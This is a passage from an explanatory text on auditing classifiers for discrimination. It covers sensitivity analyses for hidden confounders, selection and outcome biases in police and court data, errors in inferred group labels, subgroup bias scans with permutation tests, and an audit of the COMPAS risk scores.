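In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) simulated a case in which leaving out data hides discrimination. Police arrest people and write reports, and a prosecutor decides whom to charge using only each person's race, criminal history and report. Arrested black people are less likely than arrested white people to have been seen dealing drugs, so their reports are less often incriminating. This lowers their charging rate and partly offsets the prosecutor's bias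 against them.

When the analysis included the reports, the estimates were accurate and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time. Without the reports, the estimates were too low. The simulation's settings imply a shortfall of about 2 points, which is small compared with the true bias of 20 to 40 points. But with 100,000 people in each data set, the intervals were so narrow that they contained the true value at most 30% of the time.

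### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

An auditor can't rule out a hidden factor, but a *sensitivity analysis* shows how strong it would have to be to explain the result. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. In the first formal sensitivity analysis, in 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated that such a predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Few people thought that likely, which strengthened the case that smoking causes lung cancer.

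In the arrest example, the auditor can ask what would happen if the non-protected group's odds of being flagged were too low a reference for the protected group. The table multiplies those odds by the same factor at each record level:

| Factor | Expected flag rate, record | Expected flag rate, no record | Null expectation | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 40% | 5 points |
| 1.1 | 52.4% | 10.9% | 42.0% | 3.0 points |
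| 1.27 | 55.9% | 12.4% | 45.0% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 14.3% | 48.6% | −3.6 points |

A hidden factor that multiplied the odds by about 1.27 would therefore make the gap vanish.

*Rosenbaum bounds*, Paul Rosenbaum's method for addressing the same question, limit how much a hidden attribute can change a person's odds of belonging to the protected group, compared with someone who has the same covariates. An odds ratio between two variables is the same whichever one is treated as the outcome, so the limit at which the gap could vanish is also 1.27. The gap would vanish if, among people with the same record, those whom the classifier would flag regardless of their group had 1.27 times the odds of being in the protected group as those it wouldn't flag.

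Rosenbaum developed his method for studies that match people in pairs or sets. Zhao and colleagues use a related approach, the *marginal sensitivity model*, which is suited to weighting. It allows the true odds of membership, given a person's covariates and potential result, to differ from the estimated odds by at most a factor Λ. The weight in an audit is the odds of membership, so each weight can be wrong by at most that factor.

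To find the highest possible null expectation, the auditor multiplies the weight of every flagged non-protected person by Λ and divides everyone else's by Λ. In the arrest example, the weighted group originally has 160 flagged and 240 unflagged people, so the result is

$$\frac{160\,\Lambda}{160\,\Lambda+240/\Lambda}$$

Doing the opposite gives the lowest possible value.

| Λ | Null expectation | Adjusted gap |
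|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5 points |
| 1.1 | 35.5% to 44.6% | 0.4 to 9.5 points |
| 1.2 | 31.6% to 49.0% | −4.0 to 13.4 points |
| 1.5 | 22.9% to 60.0% | −15.0 to 22.1 points |

The range first includes zero when Λ is about 1.11. This is less than 1.27 mainly because some weights rise while others fall, which changes their ratio by a factor of 1.11 squared, or about 1.23. The worst-case weights also give people with a record slightly more than 75% of the total. An auditor who reports one of these numbers should therefore name the model it comes from.

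A third measure, the *E-value*, uses risk ratios instead of odds. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* credits it to Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding and explains that for a difference in rates, the analyst first divides one adjusted rate by the other. In the arrest example, this risk ratio (RR) is 45%/40%, or 1.125, so

$$\text{E-value} = RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)} = 1.125+\sqrt{1.125\times 0.125} = 1.5$$

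A hidden attribute that multiplied the flag rate by 1.5 would be just enough to explain the whole gap if every protected person had it and two thirds of the others with the same record did, making it 1.5 times as common among protected people. A rarer attribute would have to raise the flag rate more, differ more in frequency between the groups, or both.

These calculations don't establish whether such an attribute exists. To judge that, the auditor needs a benchmark, such as the recorded covariates. Prior record is 2.25 times as common in the protected group and multiplies the non-protected group's flag rate by 5, so an omitted attribute much weaker than prior record could explain the 5-point gap. The gap is therefore weak evidence that group membership has an effect, unless the auditor knows that the classifier has no other important inputs.

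Gaebler and colleagues used such benchmarks to study a prosecutor's office in a large American county. Prosecutors charged 51% of black people and 50% of white people arrested for felonies. After adjustment, the charging rate for black people was 0.8 percentage points lower than for white people, with a confidence interval for the difference from −1.8 to 0.2. The raw gap between men and women was 6 percentage points, with men charged more often, and the adjusted gap was 2.5 points.

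An omitted factor as important as criminal history couldn't have reversed the sign of either adjusted gap. One as important as the alleged offense could have reversed the racial gap. If the omitted factor were as important as everything except the alleged offense, the most extreme case they considered, the true effect of race could have exceeded 13 points. They conclude that race and sex had limited effects on charging, which is reasonable if the case files contain most of what prosecutors consider. But the calculation alone doesn't exclude a substantial effect.

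The same kind of analysis is possible for other definitions of fairness. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) estimates the worst-case effect of hidden confounding on counterfactual fairness.

### People who never enter the data

An auditor may have every relevant attribute of the people in the data and still get a misleading result because of how those people were selected. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, raise this problem for studies of what police do after stopping someone, including Ridgeway's study of traffic stops in Oakland. Police records omit the people whom officers saw but didn't stop. If officers stop minority civilians for minor reasons but white civilians only for serious ones, the two groups of stops aren't comparable.

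Suppose police stop 100 white people, all for serious crimes, and use force against 20 of them. They also stop 150 minority civilians, 100 for serious crimes and 50 for minor reasons that wouldn't have led them to stop a white person. They use force against 20 of the first 100 and about 2.5 of the other 50. If all 150 had been white, police would have used force against only 20 of them, because they wouldn't have stopped the other 50. Race therefore adds 2.5 uses of force per 150 stops, or 1.7 percentage points. But the rate of force among people stopped is 15% for minority civilians and 20% for white people, which wrongly suggests that police are biased against white people.

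Knox and colleagues derive a correction for this effect on minority civilians whom police stopped:

$$\text{effect} = \text{observed gap} + \rho \times \text{rate of force among white people stopped}$$

Here ρ is the share of minority stops that wouldn't have happened if the person had been white. In the example, ρ is one third, so the effect is −5 + 20/3, or 1.7 points. Adding covariates doesn't remove the need for a correction, because the data still lack the white people whom police let pass, who are needed for the comparison.

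Knox, Lowe and Mummolo applied the method to about 5 million pedestrian stops in New York between 2003 and 2013. An analysis that ignored bias in stopping would attribute 10% of the uses of force against black and Hispanic people to racial discrimination, while their corrected estimate was 39%. The correction depends heavily on ρ, which can't be estimated from the stop records, so they took a value of about a third from earlier research. The correction also assumes that police never stop white people in circumstances where they wouldn't stop a minority civilian. Their *Corrigendum* (2026) reports that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 for black civilians. Fixing the error changed the estimates slightly but not the conclusions.

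Gaebler and colleagues reply that whether selection causes this bias depends on which decision the researcher is studying. A prosecutor sees a case only after the arrest, so researchers can ask how the prosecutor's perception of race affects charging among the people who were arrested. For that question they need only *subset ignorability*:

$$I(z) \perp A \mid X,\, M=1 \qquad \text{for } z = 0, 1$$

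Here M=1 means that a person is in the data, and A is race as the prosecutor perceives it. Among arrested people with the same covariates X, perceived race must be unrelated to what the prosecutor would do whichever race they perceived. This can hold even if the arrests were biased, provided that X includes everything that affects the prosecutor's decision. Gaebler and colleagues show that this condition is weaker than *sequential ignorability*, a common assumption in studies of causal chains. Sequential ignorability also requires that nothing unrecorded affects both the arrest and the charge.

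The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Gaebler and colleagues accept that force is a hard case, because the same officer usually makes both decisions and it is difficult to imagine the person's race changing in between. A classifier is more like the prosecutor, because it scores a file that already exists, and the auditor may have the same file. An audit of its predictions can therefore be valid for the people in the data even if the police chose them unfairly.

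But such an audit measures only the disparity that the classifier adds. Among 1,637 drug possession cases in the county that Gaebler and colleagues studied, prosecutors charged black and white people at nearly identical rates. Black people nevertheless made up 62% of those charged, far more than their share of the county's residents.

Selection causes further problems when the audit uses outcomes. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether defendants reoffend before trial only if it releases them. Suppose that, among defendants who wouldn't reoffend if released, half of each group has a prior record, and the classifier flags 50% of those with a record and 10% of those without. The false positive rate is 30% in both groups. Now suppose judges release everyone except protected defendants with a record. The observed false positive rate is then 10%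 for the protected group and 30% for the others.

Reweighting on prior record lowers the reference rate to 10% and correctly finds no gap among the people released. But it can't show how the classifier treats protected defendants with a record, whose outcomes are unknown, so a classifier that flagged all of them would pass the same audit.

*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) shows that correcting a classifier on prejudiced data can preserve the earlier bias. Kallus and Zhou used New York stop records to train a model that chooses whom to search for weapons, and adjusted it to target 11% of the innocent people stopped in every racial group. They then reweighted the records to match the city's population. The estimated share of innocent people targeted was still 11% for white people, but 14% for black people, 15% for black Hispanic people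 and 20% for white Hispanic people.

This reweighting requires data on the target population, and it requires that selection into the data be unrelated to the outcome among people with the same covariates and group. Kallus and Zhou also assumed that, within each precinct and racial group, New York City residents show the recorded signs of suspicion as often as the people whom police stopped. That is hard to believe, since officers stopped people because of those signs. The estimates for New York depend on this assumption, although the theoretical result doesn't.

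### Outcomes that record enforcement as well as conduct

A heavily policed group, like a heavily policed district, will have more arrests for the same conduct. In *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues cite arrests for marijuana possession, which were much more common among black people despite similar rates of use.

Suppose that half of each group commits a new offense, and the classifier flags 60% of offenders and 20% of everyone else in both groups. Police catch 80% of offenders in the protected group but only 40% in the other group. An audit that treats arrests as the outcome gets these results:

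| Comparison | Using actual offenses, both groups | Using arrests, protected group | Using arrests, other group | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 26.7% | 35% | −8.3 points |
| Flagged people who have the outcome | 75% | 60% | 30% | 30 points |

The classifier makes the same errors in both groups, but the second row suggests that it favors the protected group. More of the other group's offenders escape arrest, so the audit counts more of the correct flags in that group as false positives. The third row suggests that the classifier is too lenient on protected people. If its operator responded by raising their scores, the classifier would become biased against them.

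The flag rate doesn't depend on the outcome, so bad outcome data can't distort it. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in a sensitivity analysis of standard fairness datasets. Demographic parity was the most robust measure, and predictive parity was the most fragile. Predictive parity, like the third row, compares how often the classifier's positive predictions are correct.

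They also checked how common three such problems are in realistic datasets: an outcome that stands in for what the user wants to predict, selection into the data, and decision-maker policies that affect the outcome. All the datasets they examined had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three. A bank's policy affects the outcome when, for example, it charges one group higher interest rates. The higher payments cause more defaults, which then seem to justify the bank's predictions that the group is risky.

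Ravishankar and colleagues represent distorted outcomes by multiplying the odds of the recorded outcome by a factor Δ. An auditor can vary Δ as another sensitivity analysis. Suppose people with a certain score would have a 20% chance of arrest under the enforcement that the non-protected group experiences. If heavier enforcement doubles the odds for protected people, their chance of arrest rises to 33%. A 13-point gap in outcomes at that score could therefore arise without any difference in conduct.

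They also prove that, given enough data, an auditor can detect a distortion a classifier has learned from its training data. But they assume that the outcomes used for the audit are free of that distortion. If the auditor's data contain it too, the predictions will match the recorded outcomes and the audit may find nothing wrong.

### Group labels that are inferred or wrong

Many organizations don't record race, so auditors have to infer it. A common method in American health care is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses a person's surname and the racial make-up of their neighborhood to estimate the probability that they belong to each group. An auditor can then count someone with a 70% probability of belonging to a group as 0.7 of a member.

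*De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) shows that the harm from errors in these probabilities depends on whose probabilities are wrong. For a false negative rate, it depends on the average error among people the classifier missed and the average error among people it correctly flagged. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, 200 of them in the protected group, and the classifier misses 300 of the 1,000. If the probabilities are too high by 5 points among the missed patients and right on average among the others, an estimated false negative rate of 30% for the group corresponds to a true rate of about 25%. An overall accuracy check would show an average error of only 1.5 points.

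The auditor usually doesn't know either number, so Wastvedt and colleagues treat them as sensitivity parameters. The auditor chooses a plausible range for each and reports the lowest and highest corrected rates.

Language models can now label people or documents on a large scale, which creates the same problem. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, then estimated how much more the remote jobs paid. The model rarely labeled an on-site job as remote, but it missed 55% of the remote ones. The missed jobs paid about 8% more than the remote jobs it found, partly because better-paid jobs had longer postings in which the word "remote" was easier to miss. The estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too low, as were the separate estimates for remote jobs (the ATT) and on-site jobs.

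A bias audit with inferred group labels would have the same weakness, because any protected people whom the labels miss end up in the reference group. Suppose a label misses 60 of the 300 protected people with a record in the arrest example:

| Which 60 people the label misses | Flag rate, labeled protected | Flag rate, labeled non-protected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 50% | 6 points |
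| A random 60 | 56% | 51.4% | 4.6 points |
| 60 people, of whom the classifier flagged 45 | 51.3% | 55.8% | −4.5 points |

Random misses shrink the gap, but misses related to the event can reverse it. In all three rows, everyone labeled as protected is protected, so an auditor who checked only those labels would find no errors. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the error stays the same while the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. When Farahat repeatedly resampled the job postings, the 95% interval missed the true value all 200 times.

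Farahat's remedy is to check a sample of records from both labeled groups and use the errors found there to correct the estimate. The people who check the labels shouldn't see the outcome. There was suggestive evidence that one reader who could see the salaries labeled better-paid jobs as remote more readily. In a bias audit, the checkers shouldn't see whom the classifier flagged. The remedy works only if someone can establish the true labels, for example by asking a sample of people how they identify. Otherwise, the auditor can only run a sensitivity analysis.

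## How does an auditor rule out chance, including when searching many subgroups?

Even with complete data and correct labels, an adjusted gap can be due to chance. The 1,000 people in the arrest example are a sample of everyone the classifier might score, and a different 1,000 would give a different gap.

### The standard error of the adjusted gap

Suppose first that the auditor knows the right weights and that only the flags vary by chance. The adjusted gap is an average of the gaps at each record level, so its variance is

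$$\sum_x \Pr(X=x\mid A=1)^2\left[\frac{r_1(x)\,(1-r_1(x))}{n_1(x)}+\frac{r_0(x)\,(1-r_0(x))}{n_0(x)}\right]$$

where r is the flag rate and n the number of people at each record level, with 1 for the protected group and 0 for the other. In the example, this is

$$0.75^2\left[\frac{0.56\times0.44}{300}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{200}\right]+0.25^2\left[\frac{0.12\times0.88}{100}+\frac{0.1\times0.9}{400}\right]\approx 0.00125$$

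The standard error is the square root, about 3.5 percentage points.

| | Gap | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 21.7 points | 3.0 points | 15.7 to 27.6 |
| Adjusted | 5.0 points | 3.5 points | −1.9 to 11.9 |

Chance can't plausibly explain the raw gap, but it could explain the adjusted one. If the classifier treated people with the same record alike, an adjusted gap of 5 points or more in either direction would still appear in about 16% of samples. The auditor would need about twice as many people, with the same rates, for the interval to exclude zero. The uneven weights make the adjusted gap less precise than the raw gap.

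### Bootstrapping the whole procedure

In practice, the auditor estimates the weights from the same data, so they vary by chance too. To account for this, the auditor can bootstrap the whole procedure. For each new sample, the auditor draws 1,000 people from the data, returning each one before drawing the next, then re-estimates the weights and recomputes the gap. The standard deviation of these gaps estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form a confidence interval.

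Recalculating the weights in each sample affects the standard error even in the simple example. The standard error is again about 3.5 points with new weights, but it would be 3.7 with the original ones. If a sample happened to include 220 non-protected people with a record instead of 200, the original weights would give the reference group too many people with a record. New weights would make it match the protected group again. Reusing the original weights can also make the standard error too small, as it did in Gabriel and colleagues' simulations.

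A bootstrap can't show variation that isn't in the data. In the Florida data, the death penalty rate for white defendants with black victims would be zero in every bootstrap sample, so the interval would still be too narrow.

### How the scan scores a subgroup

Testing many subgroups produces false alarms, as with the thousands of New York police officers, and Conditional Bias Scan can search far more subgroups than there were officers. It defines a subgroup by choosing one or more values of each covariate, such as people of either sex who are under 25 and have at most five prior offenses. Zhang and Neill (2016) count the possible subgroups in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, which introduced the method's forerunner, Bias Scan. An attribute with five values has 31 non-empty sets of values, so four such attributes define 31⁴, or about 924,000, subgroups. A fifth attribute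 raises the number to nearly 29 million.

To compare subgroups, Boxer and colleagues ask how much better the data fit a bias than no bias. They suppose that a bias multiplies the odds of the event by the same factor q for everyone in subgroup S. The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, at whichever q fits best:

$$F(S)=\max_q \sum_{i\in S}\Big[I_i\log q-\log\big(1-\hat I_i+q\hat I_i\big)\Big]$$

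Take 100 protected people with an expected flag rate of 40%, of whom the classifier flagged 50. The best-fitting q is 1.5, because the odds of a flag are 1 instead of 0.67. The score is

$$50\log 1.5-100\log(0.6+0.4\times1.5)\approx 2.04$$

so the observed flags are $e^{2.04}$, or 7.7, times as likely with this bias as without it. The score rises with both the size of the gap and the number of people. A subgroup of 1,000 people with the same rates would score 20.4.

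The auditor decides in advance whether to look for too many flags or too few, so a scan for excess flags uses only values of q above 1. With this restriction, a score above about 1.4 would be significant at the 5% level for a single subgroup chosen before seeing the data, if the expectations were exact.

But the expectations are themselves estimates. In the running example, the protected group as a whole scores 2.37, which would correspond to a gap of 2.2 standard errors if the 40% expectation were exact. The gap is only 1.4 standard errors once the error in that expectation is included. The scan therefore needs a significance test that accounts for this error as well as for the search over many subgroups.

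When the event is the classifier's score P, Boxer and colleagues use a different formula. They subtract the log-odds of each person's expectation from the log-odds of that person's score, and assume that without bias these differences follow a normal distribution centered on zero. The center can differ from zero even without bias, which they don't mention. Suppose half the people with certain covariates have a score of 0.5 and half have 0.9. Their expectation is 0.7, with log-odds of 0.85, but the average log-odds of their scores is 1.10. Their scores would seem inflated even if the classifier treated both groups alike. The data used for the significance test contain a similar distortion, which limits the harm.

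### How sorting makes the search fast

At any fixed q, a subgroup's score is the sum of its members' contributions. The scan can therefore consider each value of an attribute separately and keep the values that add to the score. Here is an example with four age bands of 100 people each, all with an expected flag rate of 40%:

| Age | Flagged | Adds to the score when q is between |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 55 | 1 and 3.40 |
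| 25 to 34 | 50 | 1 and 2.25 |
| 35 to 44 | 42 | 1 and 1.18 |
| 45 and over | 35 | Never |

The scan sorts the age bands by the upper ends of these ranges. If q is between 2.25 and 3.40, the best subgroup contains only people under 25. Between 1.18 and 2.25, it also includes people aged 25 to 34, and below 1.18 it includes the top three bands. These three candidates score 4.57, 6.36 and 4.97, so the best choice is everyone under 35. The scan finds the best of 15 possible sets of age bands by scoring only three. For an attribute with 20 values, it would score at most 20 of over a million possible sets.

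With several attributes, the scan optimizes one at a time, holding its choices for the others fixed, until no change to any single attribute raises the score. The resulting subgroup may not be the best overall, so the scan restarts many times from random subgroups and keeps the highest score.

The auditor can also subtract a complexity penalty for each attribute value that defines the subgroup. An attribute carries no penalty if the subgroup includes all its values. With a penalty of 1 per value, the score for people under 35 falls from 6.36 to 4.36. The penalty makes results easier to interpret and makes the scan less likely to select values that stand out by chance. In one of Zhang and Neill's searches, it reduced the number of attributes in the description from four to two while lowering the best score only from 28.6 to 24.5.

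### Comparing the best score with shuffled data

The highest of many subgroup scores will be large even if the classifier is fair. To find out how large, Boxer and colleagues copy the data and randomly shuffle the group labels, A, among all the people. They run the same scan on the shuffled copy, record its highest score, and repeat this many times. The subgroup found in the real data is significant at the 5% level if its score exceeds 95% of the highest scores from the shuffled copies.

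This accounts for the search because the auditor searches each shuffled copy in the same way. A simpler remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of subgroups. For 189 subgroups, it would require a score of about 6.0 instead of 1.4. This threshold is stricter than necessary when subgroups share many of the same people, because their scores then rise and fall together.

Shuffling is slow. A single scan of the COMPAS data took about 90 seconds, so scanning 1,000 shuffled copies one after another would take about 25 hours. The test also covers only one scan, so an auditor who ran all four versions for ten protected groups would run 40 tests and should expect about two false alarms from a fair classifier.

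### What the shuffle tests

Shuffling A among everyone breaks its link with both the event and the covariates, so the shuffled copies simulate data in which group membership is unrelated to any other variable. The null hypothesis, $I \perp A \mid (C,X)$, is weaker. It allows the protected group to have more prior records, as long as the event is equally likely in each group among people with the same record and the same C. The shuffle guarantees a 5% false alarm rate only under the stronger hypothesis that group membership is unrelated to everything else.

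The difference affects the weights. In a shuffled copy of the arrest data, about half of each group has a record, so every non-protected person has a weight of about 0.67. All 600 then count equally, which makes the expectation more precise than in the real data, where the effective sample size is 337. The shuffled copies therefore vary too little. Shuffling labels separately among the 500 people with a record and the 500 without would avoid this, because the weights would stay at 1.5 and 0.25.

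| | Shuffle among everyone | Shuffle within record levels |
|---|---|---|
| Protected people with a record | About 50% | 75% |
| Weights, with and without a record | About 0.67 and 0.67 | 1.5 and 0.25 |
| Standard error of the adjusted gap | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Chance of a gap of 5 points or more | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of a whole-group score of 2.37 or more | 5% | 8% |

These approximate figures are for testing the whole protected group, without searching subgroups. By the same calculation, if the classifier treated people with the same record alike, a test of this score at the 5% level would raise a false alarm about 8% of the time. The problem would be worse if a few people had very large weights.

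Boxer and colleagues (2023) don't discuss this effect. They say that shuffling bounds the overall false positive rate, and they warn of the opposite problem, that permutation tests can be conservative. They add that the scan is more likely to miss real bias if the expectations are poor during the test.

If the outcome model leaves out an important combination of attributes, its errors will produce high scores in the shuffled copies as well as the real data, so a real bias has to exceed a higher threshold. But the shuffle doesn't reproduce errors that arise because protected people have no non-protected counterparts. For example, no non-protected person matched the 50 protected people with two convictions. If the outcome model treats convictions as a yes/no attribute, these 50 people score 9.6 in the real data. In a shuffled copy, about 29 of them land in the non-protected group, and those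 who remain in the protected group typically score only about 3. The test could then report a significant bias when the data can't show whether there is one.

Whether the test raises too many or too few false alarms therefore depends on the data.

### Shuffling labels in line with the covariates

When the covariates have only a few combinations, the auditor can shuffle labels among people who share the same covariates and the same value of C. This test is valid for the null hypothesis itself. The 50 unmatched people have nobody to exchange labels with, so they contribute about the same score to every shuffled copy and can't produce a significant result on their own.

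With many covariates, most combinations contain too few people to shuffle. In an audit of rankings, Ferrara and colleagues instead use a *conditional randomization test*. They fit a model that predicts the protected attributes from the covariates, then use it to draw new attributes for everyone 1,000 times. In Conditional Bias Scan, the test would assign each person to the protected group with a probability equal to their propensity score. A person with a record would have a 60% chance and a person without one a 20% chance, so the redrawn copies would keep the link between group and record.

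Like the weights, the probabilities must depend on C as well as X, or the auditor would again test the wrong hypothesis. Ferrara and colleagues note that the test is exact only if the auditor knows the true probabilities, so a poor propensity model can distort the test.

In synthetic tests where they controlled how much the protected attributes directly influenced a ranking, their method reported influence only where there was some. A rival method with an ordinary permutation test reported influence in nearly every setting, including most of those with none. The two methods also measure dependence differently, so the permutation test may not be the only reason their results differed.

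A third option is to keep the labels and simulate the events. Zhang and Neill test their scan by drawing new outcomes from the classifier's predicted probabilities, which shows what scores to expect if the predictions are right. An auditor could adapt this to Conditional Bias Scan by drawing everyone's event from the outcome model, then repeating the whole procedure. The groups would keep their real covariates and weights, but the test would depend on the outcome model being right.

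### How well does the scan find planted bias?

Boxer and colleagues (2023) tested the scan on 100 semi-synthetic datasets. They took the attributes of real defendants from the COMPAS data and generated the outcomes and predictions themselves. In each dataset, they chose a protected group at random, then a subgroup of it defined by two attributes, and planted a bias in that subgroup.

They either raised the subgroup's predicted log-odds without changing its true risk, or lowered its true log-odds without changing the predictions. Both methods made the predictions too high for that subgroup. These biases were large. A typical shift of 1 in the log-odds would turn a predicted risk of 50% into 73%.

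They measured accuracy by the overlap between the planted subgroup and the one the scan found:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{people in both subgroups}}{\text{people in either subgroup}}$$

For example, if the planted subgroup has 100 people, the scan finds 120, and 80 are in both, the accuracy is 80/140, or 57%.

*GerryFair* and *Multiaccuracy Boost* also search for badly served subgroups, but they do so while training or correcting a classifier. GerryFair uses linear regressions to find people whose predictions differ from the overall error rate, and Multiaccuracy Boost looks for patterns in the differences between predictions and outcomes. In a comparison, all four versions of Conditional Bias Scan located the planted subgroups more accurately than either method. Separation scans did best when the bias was in the predictions, and sufficiency scans did best when it was in the outcomes.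 GerryFair and Multiaccuracy Boost were nearly as accurate as the scans when the bias affected the whole protected group.

The comparison favors Conditional Bias Scan in several ways. The planted subgroups were defined by sets of attribute values, which is the kind of subgroup it searches for, and real bias may not fit such definitions. Boxer and colleagues also had to adapt both competitors, neither of which lets the auditor choose a direction of bias, and they acknowledge that neither may have been built to locate subgroups precisely. The search was also often small. For example, when race defines the protected group, the other four attributes allow only 189 subgroups.

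The results also don't show how often the shuffle test finds a significant bias when there is none. Overlap measures only whether the scan's best subgroup is the right one when there is a bias to find.

Zhang and Neill give some evidence that searching for whole subgroups helps. They planted bias affecting 100 people and compared their scan with a lasso regression, which selects individual combinations of attributes. The lasso did better when the bias was concentrated in one combination of two or three attributes. When they spread the bias across several related combinations, their scan detected it about 60% of the time and the lasso about 25%.

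### When base rates differ without bias

In another experiment, Boxer and colleagues raised both the true risk and the predicted risk of a protected subgroup. The predictions remained accurate, but the separation scans still picked out the subgroup.

As before, accurate scores can conflict with separation. Suppose people with the same covariates have a 41% risk inside the protected group and a 30% risk outside it. Accurate scores for them differ by 11 points, even among those who don't go on to have the outcome, and a separation scan detects that gap.

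The sufficiency scan for predictions did not react to these shifts, but the one for recommendations did when the protected subgroup's risk was much lower than that of its counterparts, because a yes/no flag gives too little information about how low a person's risk is.

A difference in base rates can also hide a real bias. When the planted bias was in the outcomes, the separation scans were almost perfectly accurate if the subgroup had a much higher base rate, but their accuracy was close to zero if its base rate was much lower. The sufficiency scan for predictions was accurate in both cases.

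But sufficiency scans miss inflated predictions when the covariates already include everything the classifier uses, so an auditor shouldn't rely on one version alone.

### Other ways to audit many groups

Some methods report only the largest gap. HumanCompatible's *Bias Detection* software, for example, searches for the subgroup that differs most, in percentage points, from everyone outside it. An auditor would still need to know how large a gap chance alone could produce.

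When the data contain too few people from some intersections, an auditor who can query the model may be able to create test cases. In *Scalable Intersectional Bias Auditing in Vision-Language Models through Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Bin, Choi and colleagues propose this for models that interpret images, systematically sampling combinations of identities and using image generators to make up for scarce data.

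Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, offer stronger statistical guarantees for a list of groups. Their method compares each group's results with a target, such as the average for the whole population, and uses a bootstrap to do one of two things:

- *Certification* gives a bound on every group's gap, such that all the bounds hold at once with, say, 90% probability. In one simulation, they did so 84% of the time with 100 people and about 90% of the time with 1,600.
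- *Flagging* lists the groups whose gaps exceed a chosen size and limits the expected share of false flags. With a limit of 10% in a test on census data, the actual share was at most 4.5%.

Conditional Bias Scan returns one subgroup per search. A significant result is evidence of bias somewhere in the protected group, but it doesn't show that the classifier is biased against every part of the subgroup found, or that the attributes interact. If a classifier flagged women too often and young people too often, young women could have the highest score even if the classifier had no additional bias against people who were both.

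Cherian and Candès's method uses the same target for every group, which is its main drawback for this kind of audit. It would need an extension to give each subgroup its own null expectation, so for now it mostly finds raw gaps.

They also suggest a method for very large collections of groups, which suits Conditional Bias Scan well. The auditor splits the data at random, searches for subgroups in one half and tests them in the other. Because the search didn't use the second half, the auditor can calculate the subgroup's adjusted gap there and bootstrap it as usual, without shuffling labels.

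Splitting the data also corrects overestimates of bias. A search favors subgroups whose gaps are enlarged by chance, so the gap in the data used for the search is usually too big. When Zhang and Neill checked their significant subgroups in held-out data, the biases had the same direction but were smaller. However, each half of the data has fewer people than the full dataset, which makes bias against small intersectional groups harder to detect.

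## What did such an audit find in the COMPAS risk scores?

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a risk assessment tool that American judges use in decisions such as whom to release before trial. *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017) describes it as a proprietary program from the company Northpointe that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date, reoffend or reoffend violently. Each prediction is a score from 1 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk.

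In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with defendants' arrests over the next two years. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people as higher-risk nearly twice as often as white people. This comparison of error rates was in effect a test for separation. Northpointe replied that the fair comparison is how often a high-risk rating turns out to be right, which is in effect a test for sufficiency. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, recount other researchers' objection that black defendants have higher scores partly because they have more prior arrests. But ProPublica had also run regressions that controlled for criminal history, and black defendants still had higher scores than otherwise similar people.

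### What the scan found

Boxer and colleagues ran Conditional Bias Scan on ProPublica's data. All figures cited here from their audit come from the 2023 version of their paper. The abstract of the 2026 version reports statistically significant intersectional biases in COMPAS but gives no numbers.

The audit used the COMPAS scores of 6,172 defendants, along with each person's race, sex, age (under 25, or 25 and over), charge (misdemeanor or felony) and number of prior offenses (none, one to five, or more than five). "Reoffending" means a new arrest within two years. A score of 5 or more counted as a flag. To turn the scores into probabilities, Boxer and colleagues gave each defendant the reoffending rate of everyone with the same score. This makes the probabilities right on average, so the sufficiency scan tests whether defendants with the same score reoffend at the same rate in each group,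 not whether COMPAS's own probabilities are accurate.

The scans looked only for errors that could harm the protected group. The separation scans looked for inflated scores or too many flags among people who didn't reoffend. The sufficiency scans looked for people who reoffended less often than others with the same score or flag.

| Protected group | Scan | Subgroup found | Its rate | Raw rate of its counterparts | Scan score |
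|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Separation, recommendations | Men | 44% flagged | 19% | 100.9 |
| Black | Separation, predictions | Men | 45% average risk | 35% | 41.9 |
| Black | Sufficiency, predictions | Women | 37% reoffended | 34% | 2.2 |
| Black | Sufficiency, recommendations | 25 and over, up to five priors | 50% reoffended | 52% | 0.3 |
| Under 25 | Separation, recommendations | Felony charges | 55% flagged | 29% | 149.2 |
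| 25 and over | Sufficiency, predictions | Men with up to five priors | 35% reoffended | 59% | 92.6 |
| 25 and over | Sufficiency, recommendations | Men with up to five priors | 52% reoffended | 67% | 52.9 |

The results in the third and fourth rows were not statistically significant. For black defendants, the scan found a large violation of separation but no significant violation of sufficiency, which is consistent with both sides of the earlier dispute.

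The audit also found that the separation violation was strongest among men. Among all defendants who didn't reoffend, COMPAS flagged 42% of black people and 20% of others, a slightly smaller gap than among men alone. The published counts imply flag rates of roughly 35% for black women and 23% for other women, though rounding could move each figure by about 4 points. The raw gap for women is around half the gap for men.

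### Why the criteria disagree

Separation and sufficiency conflict when base rates differ, as they do here. The published counts imply that, among defendants aged 25 and over, about 49% of black defendants and 36% of others reoffended.

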